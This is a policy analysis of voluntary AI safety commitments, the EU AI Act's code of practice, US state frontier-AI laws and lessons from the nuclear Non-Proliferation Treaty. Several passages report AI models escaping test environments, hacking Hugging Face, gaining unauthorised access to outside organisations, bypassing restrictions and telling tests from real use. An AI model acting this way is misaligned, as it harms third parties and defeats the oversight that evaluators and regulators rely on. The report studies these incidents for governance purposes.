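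Under the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a strengthened commitment entirely as a weakened one, but when they did mention a weakened one, they described it less clearly. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and people who write changelogs may just be more eager to describe new features.

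A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed the doubtful cases, had the model repeat the work three times, and had two other Claude models code a sample of fifty. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, although the results are not favorable to it.

The finding that companies loosened existing commitments is fairly solid, but the lenient figure of 30% could easily change with another coder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two other models scored above 0.9 against the final codes on whether a change was material and which way it went. They scored about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, below the usual minimum of 0.667. During the review, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure moved only from 67% to 64% and the share of weakening from 77%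 to 75%.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds.

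The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios pointed out, and several of its reviewers share that view. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised. Its overall grades are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but the companies' own documents confirm its claim about the pause pledges.

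On the index, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul, scored 0.87 and 0.47. Zhipu and Mistral, which signed but published no framework, scored 0.88 and 0.33. Four companies are too few to prove much, but those that signed without publishing did not score visibly better than those that never signed. Publishing a framework did not guarantee a high score either, since xAI has one and scored 0.65.

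### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made the best-known of these pledges. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety rules. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account of the revision.

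Anthropic kept a narrower pledge. If a model in training proved as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company would pause until that security was in place. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed this pledge too. Anthropic instead committed to delay development as needed when it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

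This time the company announced the change and gave its reasons. In the passage Zhu quotes, it said it would rather acknowledge the difficulties openly and restructure the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels. It wanted promises that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it would separately set out the risks it thought the whole industry had to address together. The new version also commits Anthropic to publish regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic has since issued four more versions, up to 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

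There is a serious argument for the change. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, a rival builds the dangerous model anyway, and the more cautious developer has less influence over what happens next. But the new condition will seldom be met, because the leading developers usually release comparable models within months of one another. A pledge that applies only to a clear leader may never bind anyone. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

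Other companies had already made similar changes. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, a change the company disclosed in its changelog. DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets it consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models when making release decisions. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

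The management school could reply that the Seoul text expected approaches to evolve with the science, and that some of these changes reflect learning. But conditions about competitors respond to the market rather than to the science. This fits the pattern Downs and colleagues described. Companies gave up little by promising to stop in 2023, when the thresholds looked distant. By 2026 they were holding back some models as too dangerous for unrestricted release, so keeping the promise could have meant giving up a lead or a product, and they faced no penalty for breaking it.

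In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. The Seoul commitments did not create such an arrangement.

### What would have happened without Seoul?

The best defence of the commitments starts with when the companies published their frameworks. According to Zhu's list, eight companies published a first framework after signing, seven of them between 3 and 17 February 2025. Meta published on the 3rd, G42 on the 6th, Microsoft on the 8th, Amazon on the 9th, xAI (a draft) on the 10th, Cohere on the 11th and Nvidia on the 17th. The summit took place on the 10th and 11th. Seven companies in different countries and lines of business are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document in the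 same fortnight by chance.

This timing is better evidence that the commitments had an effect than the scores are, because a selection effect cannot easily explain it. Companies that cared about safety might have published without being asked, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but they would not all have chosen the same two weeks. The Seoul deadline at least determined when these companies published, and without it some of them, especially the smaller ones, would probably have published nothing.

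However, Zhu found no company that published its first framework after the 17 February 2025 deadline. The eight that missed it faced no consequences, and no later deadline or further benefit gave them a reason to catch up. Responsible Care also let its members improve at their own pace and did not penalize those that fell behind.

The commitments may have mattered more for what governments did next. The White House had called its own list "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When the Seoul companies signed, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that agreement on basic standards "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The EU's code and a California law now require large developers to have safety frameworks, and both ask for things the voluntary frameworks already contained, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When told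 that such rules were impractical, legislators could point to companies that had already written them down.

Nobody can show that these laws depended on the commitments. EU lawmakers were working on the AI Act two years before the White House list. Because companies had written the first frameworks for themselves, lawmakers also let each developer define its own thresholds. Still, a legal duty to have a framework is easier to draft when a dozen examples exist.

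Zhu could count the weakened commitments only because seven companies had published successive versions. For Mistral and MiniMax, there are no successive versions to compare, so outsiders cannot tell whether their safety practices have improved or declined since they signed.

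## What changes when a voluntary AI code is followed by legal enforcement?

The Seoul commitments carried no penalties, but the EU backed its voluntary code with a law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025, and a company could sign it before fully complying. Matching legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that broke them. Signatories therefore knew when the leniency would end, as developing countries did under the Montreal Protocol.

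The code is the closest example in AI of a rule that admits members before they comply and sets a real deadline for compliance. But the evidence covers only four months of enforcement, during which the Commission has demanded information and fined no one.

### The code and the law behind it

The AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

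The code's chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security describe practical ways to meet those duties. The European Commission maintains in its questions and answers on the code that the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act.

A signatory can more easily prove that it obeys the law, because the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code. Other companies must prove it by their own methods. On its page about signing, the Commission asks them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can sign some chapters and not others, and can withdraw at any time.

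This arrangement preserves much of the leverage that is usually lost when members are admitted early. The main penalties come from the Act, so the Commission can impose them on signatories and non-signatories. Canada escaped its Kyoto penalty by leaving the treaty, but a company that withdraws from the code must still obey the Act unless it keeps its models out of the EU. Meta did that with one model in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, so companies can credibly threaten to leave, but doing so means giving up a very large market.

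### Two versions of the grace period

In the questions and answers, the Commission promised that during the first year the AI Office, its enforcement arm, would not treat signatories that had yet to implement everything as having broken the code. It also said the office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". From 2 August 2026, the Commission would enforce all the obligations with fines.

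The AI Office makes a weaker promise on the page about signing, where it "will not necessarily consider" signatories that are behind "to have broken their commitments". The page makes no equivalent promise about violations of the Act and gives no end date for the leniency. In both versions the AI Office would regard these signatories as acting in good faith and help them catch up. A company that was slow to install the code's cybersecurity measures could feel safe for a year under the first version, but under the second it depended on the AI Office's judgement.

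Even the stronger promise was worth less than it seems, because the Commission could not fine any company that year, signatory or not. The promise would matter mainly if the Commission later examined a company's conduct during that year.

The grace period also had no intermediate targets, such as a date by which half the measures had to be in place. The AI Office instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. Signatories also met in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about models in real use could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

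Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The extra time is of little help to frontier developers, because they usually replace their models within months.

### Who signed, and what they did next

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. In April, the page had listed 28 companies plus xAI. Eight small organisations disappeared from the list in between and one joined, but no large developer left. The Commission gave no reason on the page, so the eight may have withdrawn, or officials may have decided that they did not belong on the list.

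Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission disagrees, but the two positions are fairly close. The Act's duties are broad, and a company may reasonably prefer to interpret them itself rather than accept the code's detailed version.

By June 2026, Meta was also the only major US developer that had not agreed to voluntary federal review of its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yet in Zhu's study, Meta added more commitments to its safety framework than any signatory of the code did.

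xAI objected to the code's copyright rules as overreach. It therefore has to prove compliance on copyright and transparency by other means. Its signature on the safety chapter did not make it more open about changes to its framework. Nor did signing stop Anthropic from removing its last pause pledge halfway through the grace year.

Mistral signed the code but never published the framework it had promised at Seoul. The code requires a company with a systemic-risk model to write a framework and send it to the AI Office. The company must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral may therefore have written a framework for the EU, but outsiders may be unable to tell. A regulator with legal powers can see more than the public can, but researchers like Zhu may have less to study if companies send it their safety documents instead of publishing them.

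### The first requests for information

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, described supervision before August as very cooperative, and read the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

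Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain to the European Commission how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that not every developer had received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients.

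More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They had failed to publish the summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

During tests in the summer, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, the AI Office asked both companies for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

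The questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers are not public. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

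An investigation would test how broadly the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models a company uses only for research and development before release, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

The Commission could still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, because the Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess dangers that arise from development. A company could reply that this duty applies only to models it has put on the market. If the company wins that argument, the code's firm deadline will have applied to rules that do not cover one of the most serious risks.

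### Will companies expect to be fined?

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. If Meta saw a 1% chance of that fine, the expected cost would be only $60 million, so the threat depends heavily on whether companies believe the AI Office will act.

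The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates advanced models. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people, and the Commission hoped to add about 40 in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). Those posts depend on the next budget, and the first contracts last one year, according to the European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

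If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, some of whom work on other parts of the Act. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Headcount matters because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model scored in tests. To help with this, the AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.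 The law firm CMS described draft rules that would let the Commission appoint outside experts and require access to a model's source code and weights.

Central enforcement has the clear advantage of not depending on each EU country to set up its own authorities. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, and every EU country had to appoint its authorities and a contact point by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list showed contact points in only eight of the 27 countries, so most governments were also missing the law's deadlines.

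### American states write the frameworks into law

Three American states have moved more directly from voluntary promises to law by requiring large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. Details of the New York and Illinois laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

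| Law | Duties begin | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Manage systemic risks; report serious incidents; publish training-data summaries | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | No required audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No required audit |
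| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

SB 53 fixes two weaknesses of the Seoul commitments. A large developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and explain why it made the change, which the Seoul signatories had also promised but often failed to do. The state can fine a company for not following its own framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may help safety staff who want their employer to keep its commitments.

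The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York, or about 0.0005% of Meta's annual revenue. Bad publicity, lawsuits and investor scrutiny probably matter more to a company of that size.

Illinois comes closest to an admit-first timetable. Developers work under the law for a year before the first audits, which will check whether they do what they have written down. As with Responsible Care's certification, the audits' effect will largely depend on whether anyone acts on the findings.

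The state laws may also cover more of development than the EU Act does. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, argued that the EU Act leaves a gap for unreleased models. Zhang noted that the Illinois law covers development as well as release, although its main disclosure duties begin with release. California requires large developers to report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which would include some unreleased models.

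### Signing, the deadline or the law?

Of the three, signing is the hardest to credit with any change in companies' conduct. Nearly every large Western developer signed, so Meta is almost the only comparison, and the Act binds Meta too. Most of the companies that signed already had safety frameworks. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers are implementing the code, but it has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check this.

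There is better evidence on how companies respond to a legal duty before anyone can enforce it. The duty to publish a training-data summary has applied to new models since August 2025. According to Euractiv, many companies had supplied no summary or one with little detail. Some of them may have had only older models, which are exempt until 2027, but the requests to more than 30 companies suggest that much of the required work was not done in a year without fines. If most of them publish proper summaries in the coming months, the start of penalties will be the most likely reason.

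The effect on safety practices is harder to judge, because several laws arrived at about the same time. A company that rewrote its framework in 2026 might have been responding to the EU, to California or to its own experience. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. OpenAI probably would not have done so without the law, but it also disclosed the breach publicly.

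The laws may also have weakened some voluntary promises. When a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Microsoft, for example, cited regulation when it cut back the reviews of its framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the pause pledge from the voluntary policy.

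The EU is better protected against this than the states, because the AI Act sets duties that companies cannot rewrite and the AI Office can judge whether a company's measures are adequate. California mostly lets companies decide what to promise.

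## Does the answer change when a single unsafe member can cause great harm?

If a country misses its target under the Paris Agreement, other countries can make up the difference by cutting their emissions further. Precautions against AI accidents do not always work this way. If a careless developer releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the care that other developers took does not undo the harm. This could justify a stricter entry rule, because each unready member is more dangerous, or a looser one, because a developer that is refused entry can still cause the accident.

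### Sums and weakest links

A public good is something everyone can enjoy once it exists, whether or not they helped provide it. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary on climate talks from Resources, points out that these goods depend on countries' efforts in different ways. Limiting climate change depends on everyone's total effort, eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, and deflecting an asteroid would depend on the country that made the best attempt.

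The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease could have spread again, no matter how thoroughly other countries had vaccinated.

Countries have less reason to leave the work to others when the weakest effort sets the result than when efforts add up, because a country that holds back also hurts itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. In the smallpox campaign, the weak link was usually a country that lacked the means to do its part. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and that raising the money was hard even though the benefits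 exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1.

A meet-first rule would have made no sense for smallpox, because shutting a country out of the campaign until it had eliminated the disease would have left the virus in place and denied the country help. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett even doubts that a treaty is the right instrument for weakest-link goods, because they require everyone to take part and treaties are voluntary.

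AI safety is harder than eradicating smallpox in one respect. No government wanted to keep the virus, but a developer that skips safety tests saves money and releases its model sooner, while other people bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. The developer's incentives are like those of a polluting country, and its failure alone can undermine everyone else's efforts.

A careful developer still reduces the total risk of accidents when others are careless, though, so accident risk is not a strict weakest-link problem. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) models a similar middle case, the "weaker link", in which effort above the lowest level still helps but by less and less.

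### Ten developers

Suppose there are ten developers, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious accident in any year if it complies with a regime's safety rules and a 5% chance if it does not. The accidents are independent. If *a* developers comply and *b* do not, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.995ᵃ × 0.95ᵇ.

The total risk is then 4.9% if all ten developers comply, 9.2% if one does not and 24.5% if five do not. One careless developer nearly doubles the risk, and extra care by the others cannot make up for it. If five developers are careless and the other five eliminate their own risk, the total falls only from 24.5% to 22.6%. Bringing just one careless developer into compliance would lower it more, to 21.0%.

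Suppose the five careless developers apply to join. Under an admit-first rule, all five get in, and inspections and advice halve the risk each one poses, although none complies fully. The total risk is 14.1%. Under a meet-first rule, three reform completely in order to join, and the other two stay outside and change nothing. The total risk is 13.3%, which is slightly lower even though two dangerous developers have no oversight.

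A lead that small depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Admit-first | Meet-first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| Only two of the five reform in order to join | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| Admission cuts each newcomer's risk by 60% instead of 50% | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| One existing member sees newcomers fall short and stops complying | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| Membership doubles the risk that newcomers pose before inspections halve it | 24.5% | 13.3% |

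The meet-first rule does worse than admitting members before they comply if it gets two candidates to comply instead of three, or if early admission cuts the newcomers' risk by more than about 54%. It does much better if admitting unready members lowers standards among the others or gives the newcomers something dangerous.

The figures also assume that candidates reform immediately. If the three need a year to qualify, the risk for that year is 24.5% under the meet-first rule and 14.1% under the admit-first rule. After that, the annual risk is less than one percentage point lower under the meet-first rule, so it would take another 13 or 14 years to make up for the first year. This is a strong argument for admitting members early when the technology is already dangerous, provided that admission reduces the risk at once.

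If the regime expels one of the five newcomers and its risk goes back to 5%, the total risk rises from 14.1% to 16.3%, which makes the members that expelled it less safe. Barrett's 2006 chapter argues that a threat is credible only if the countries that must carry it out are better off doing so. Expulsion would meet that condition here only if it frightened the other newcomers into complying. If the remaining four complied fully, the total would fall to 9.2%.

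### North Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty governs one of the most dangerous technologies there is, yet it admits states without nuclear weapons before inspections begin. These states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. A new member has 18 months to bring an inspection agreement, called a safeguards agreement, into force, according to Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from the agency's history.

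North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985, so its safeguards agreement was due in mid-1987. The Soviet Union had urged it to join and would apparently supply two reactors only if it did, according to Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010). North Korea then set its own conditions. In February 1990 it asked the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and called for an end to the two countries' joint military exercises, according to an SSPC fact sheet. It also wanted the right to declare the safeguards agreement void later. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late.

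During that time, North Korea was building up its nuclear facilities. In 1986 it started up a reactor it had built itself, and around 1987 it began building a large plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. It was a member of the treaty throughout, but no inspector could see either site.

Inspectors arrived in May 1992. North Korea showed them less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in one operation in 1990. The inspectors' analysis suggested several operations, and therefore undeclared plutonium, although they could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms. American satellite images showed two more buildings of a kind that usually holds nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them by planting trees. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused,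 and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

The United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it took effect. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how the reactor had been used. That October, the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme while IAEA inspectors watched, and the United States would arrange fuel oil and two modern reactors at an estimated cost of $4 billion.

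The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium for weapons. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### What each side got from admission

The other parties got early warning of North Korea's nuclear program. Before 1992 the IAEA officially knew of only one small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related facility. North Korea's report then listed a second reactor, two much larger ones under construction and the separation plant. Inspectors' samples showed that its account of its plutonium was false, fourteen years before its first nuclear test. From 1994 to 2002 inspectors also stayed at the main nuclear site and could confirm that the freeze was holding there.

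Some of the warning would have come without membership. American satellites found the waste buildings, and American and Soviet officials were discussing the North Korean reactor before any inspection under the agreement. But only people who could take samples, not satellites, could find out how many times North Korea had separated plutonium.

North Korea was a member for more than six years before inspections started. Membership seems to have added little to its technical knowledge, because the Soviet reactors that had probably persuaded it to join never arrived, and it was building its own reactors to a design Britain had used in the 1950s. But membership did give it something to bargain with. In return for staying in the treaty and stopping its plutonium work, it won the promise of reactors, oil and better diplomatic relations, and the deal delayed full inspection by at least five years.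 Critics in the United States complained that it was being rewarded for giving up something it should never have started, but according to Fischer, none of them had a credible alternative.

The Soviet Union seems to have made a mistake by offering North Korea reactors for joining the treaty, which required almost no concessions, rather than for accepting inspectors, which would have required large ones. If the reactors or treaty membership had depended on a working safeguards agreement, North Korea might have accepted inspectors before it built the separation plant, or it might have stayed outside the treaty. Nobody can know which, but if it had stayed outside, other governments would at least not have counted it as a member.

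Enforcement was weak as well. In May 1993 the UN Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The treaty's members have never agreed on a statement about whether the 2003 withdrawal was valid. At the 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without an agreed text, negotiators dropped every reference to North Korea from the draft, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*.

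### Most late members were harmless

North Korea was one of many members to miss the 18-month deadline. In late 2019 ten members without nuclear weapons still had no safeguards agreement in force, years after joining the treaty, according to an IAEA statement. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that three were left by June 2025. Somalia, a treaty member since 1970, and Guinea brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which leaves one.

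These countries have little or no nuclear industry, so their delay endangered nobody. But because so many harmless members were overdue, an overdue agreement was not much of a warning sign in the one case where it should have been. The treaty gave a country with no reactor and a country building a plutonium plant the same 18 months, with no penalty for missing the deadline.

Thirteen other countries have an older form of agreement that suspends most of the inspectors' rights because those countries declared very little nuclear material. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 to replace that form. Twenty years later the agency says it can no longer draw any conclusion about those countries.

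### Why AI is harder to admit on trust

North Korea began building its reactor in 1979 and started it up in 1986, so 18 months was short compared with the length of a weapons programme. AI development is much faster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes companies training a frontier model once or twice a year. At that pace, a newcomer with 18 months' grace could train up to three frontier models before anyone checked them.

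Each model may also be dangerous in ways the last one was not. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew between early 2025 and early 2026 from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. They have grown far longer since. A newcomer may therefore spend its transition period working to meet rules for systems it no longer builds.

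The rules can go out of date. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, officials there kept it secret and it spread around the world within weeks. Barrett's 2006 chapter notes that China was already bound by the World Health Organization's regulations, but these required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Hiding SARS therefore did not break them.

The knowledge that members share is another difficulty. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without learning how to design a warhead. In AI, the knowledge needed to test whether a model can help make a weapon overlaps with the knowledge needed to make one, and a regime that expels a member cannot take that knowledge back. Belfield would rely instead on access to the most advanced chips, which governments can cut off. Developers need new chips for each generation of models, so a government that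 controls the supply keeps some leverage for as long as the developer wants to stay at the frontier.

Checking compliance is also harder for AI than for nuclear programs. Nuclear inspectors could work out what had happened in 1990 from waste they sampled in 1992. Training a model uses a lot of electricity and many chips, but inspectors can't tell from either what the model learned. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips and treat a late answer as a sign that the chip is busy with something undeclared. The auditors would learn that someone was using the chip, but not what for.

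Testing the finished model helps less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could pass unnoticed. Developers can also miss warning signs in their own laboratories. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, while the company's agents were bypassing restrictions during internal tests, but understood its significance only after an audit in July. A visiting inspector could easily take longer than the two months or so that the company needed to interpret its own records.

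Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that independent evaluators can examine a system and warn about it but cannot stop it. The IAEA was in much the same position in 1993, when it found and reported the discrepancy but then depended on governments that disagreed about what to do.

Finally, a developer that joins before it complies can benefit from the regime's reputation. Polluting chemical companies may have joined Responsible Care for that reason. Governments could judge North Korea by their own intelligence rather than by its membership, but a hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier has no such source. If customers trust a careless member with more sensitive work, its accidents become more likely or more harmful. In the last row of the table, a doubling of the newcomers' risk, from misplaced trust or shared methods, would cancel everything that inspections had achieved.

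### Outsiders are harder to see

The best argument for early admission is that members often know nothing about what non-members are doing. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons without having to open their weapons plants to its inspectors. North Korea has had no inspectors since April 2009, when it ended all cooperation with the IAEA. Belfield notes that until recently governments learned of a new frontier AI model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. They might never learn of a model that a company uses only internally.

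Large AI developers cannot hide completely. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training run possible by 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Governments can therefore find out who can train a frontier model, including developers outside any agreement, but they cannot tell from power use whether a developer tests its models or guards them properly. Belfield also warns that tracking developers this way would be much less effective if better algorithms reduced the computing needed, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

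Membership alone does not solve this. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has a safeguards agreement in force, yet according to the European Union's statement, inspectors could not verify the highly enriched uranium Iran had previously declared. A member is easier to observe than a non-member only if it lets inspectors in. In the example of the ten developers, that access halves the newcomers' risk. If all five newcomers joined but admitted no inspectors, as North Korea did between 1985 and 1992, the yearly chance of a serious accident would stay at 24.5%, and their customers would see less reason to worry about it.

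## What rules would an admit-first AI safety agreement need?

An admit-first agreement gains little from a member it cannot inspect, so inspectors need access from the start. The earlier cases are also relevant to when members must meet their duties, how they receive benefits, who votes, who checks compliance, how suspension works and what members lose by leaving. No AI agreement has tried all of these rules together, so the case for them rests on analogy, and each could deter candidates.

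### What must be true on the first day

A developer without a safety framework can still let inspectors in, list the models it is training and using, and report serious incidents, so these duties should begin on the day it joins. North Korea used its years without inspectors to build much of a plutonium plant, and a developer could likewise train its most dangerous model during a transition period. Outsiders should therefore test any new model stronger than the developer's last one before it goes into use.

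The drawback is that some candidates will refuse. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, and that commercial and security interests make such access highly unlikely. Some companies have granted a version of it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the British and American safety institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But those companies agreed to tests by their own government and a close ally. They would be less willing to admit a rival government's inspectors, so the first-day duty should require only the access needed to catch a serious breach.

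### Dates and benefits

Developing countries met the last of the Montreal Protocol's series of CFC deadlines. The Seoul commitments had only one deadline, and no signatory has published a first framework since the month it fell in. An AI agreement therefore needs several deadlines, and some should depend on what the developer does. A framework could be due after four months or before the next major release, whichever comes sooner. The drawback is that fixed dates are rigid, so an honest newcomer that runs into a technical problem can miss one too.

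A newcomer should receive benefits as it meets each requirement, much as China received payments from the Montreal Protocol's fund. Adan and colleagues suggest a possible order for AI. Safety institutes can share, with little risk, definitions of an incident, software for running tests and lessons from setting up an institute. They have more reason to withhold details of a model's design and techniques for drawing out its hidden abilities. A newcomer could get the safer material immediately and the rest after a security audit.

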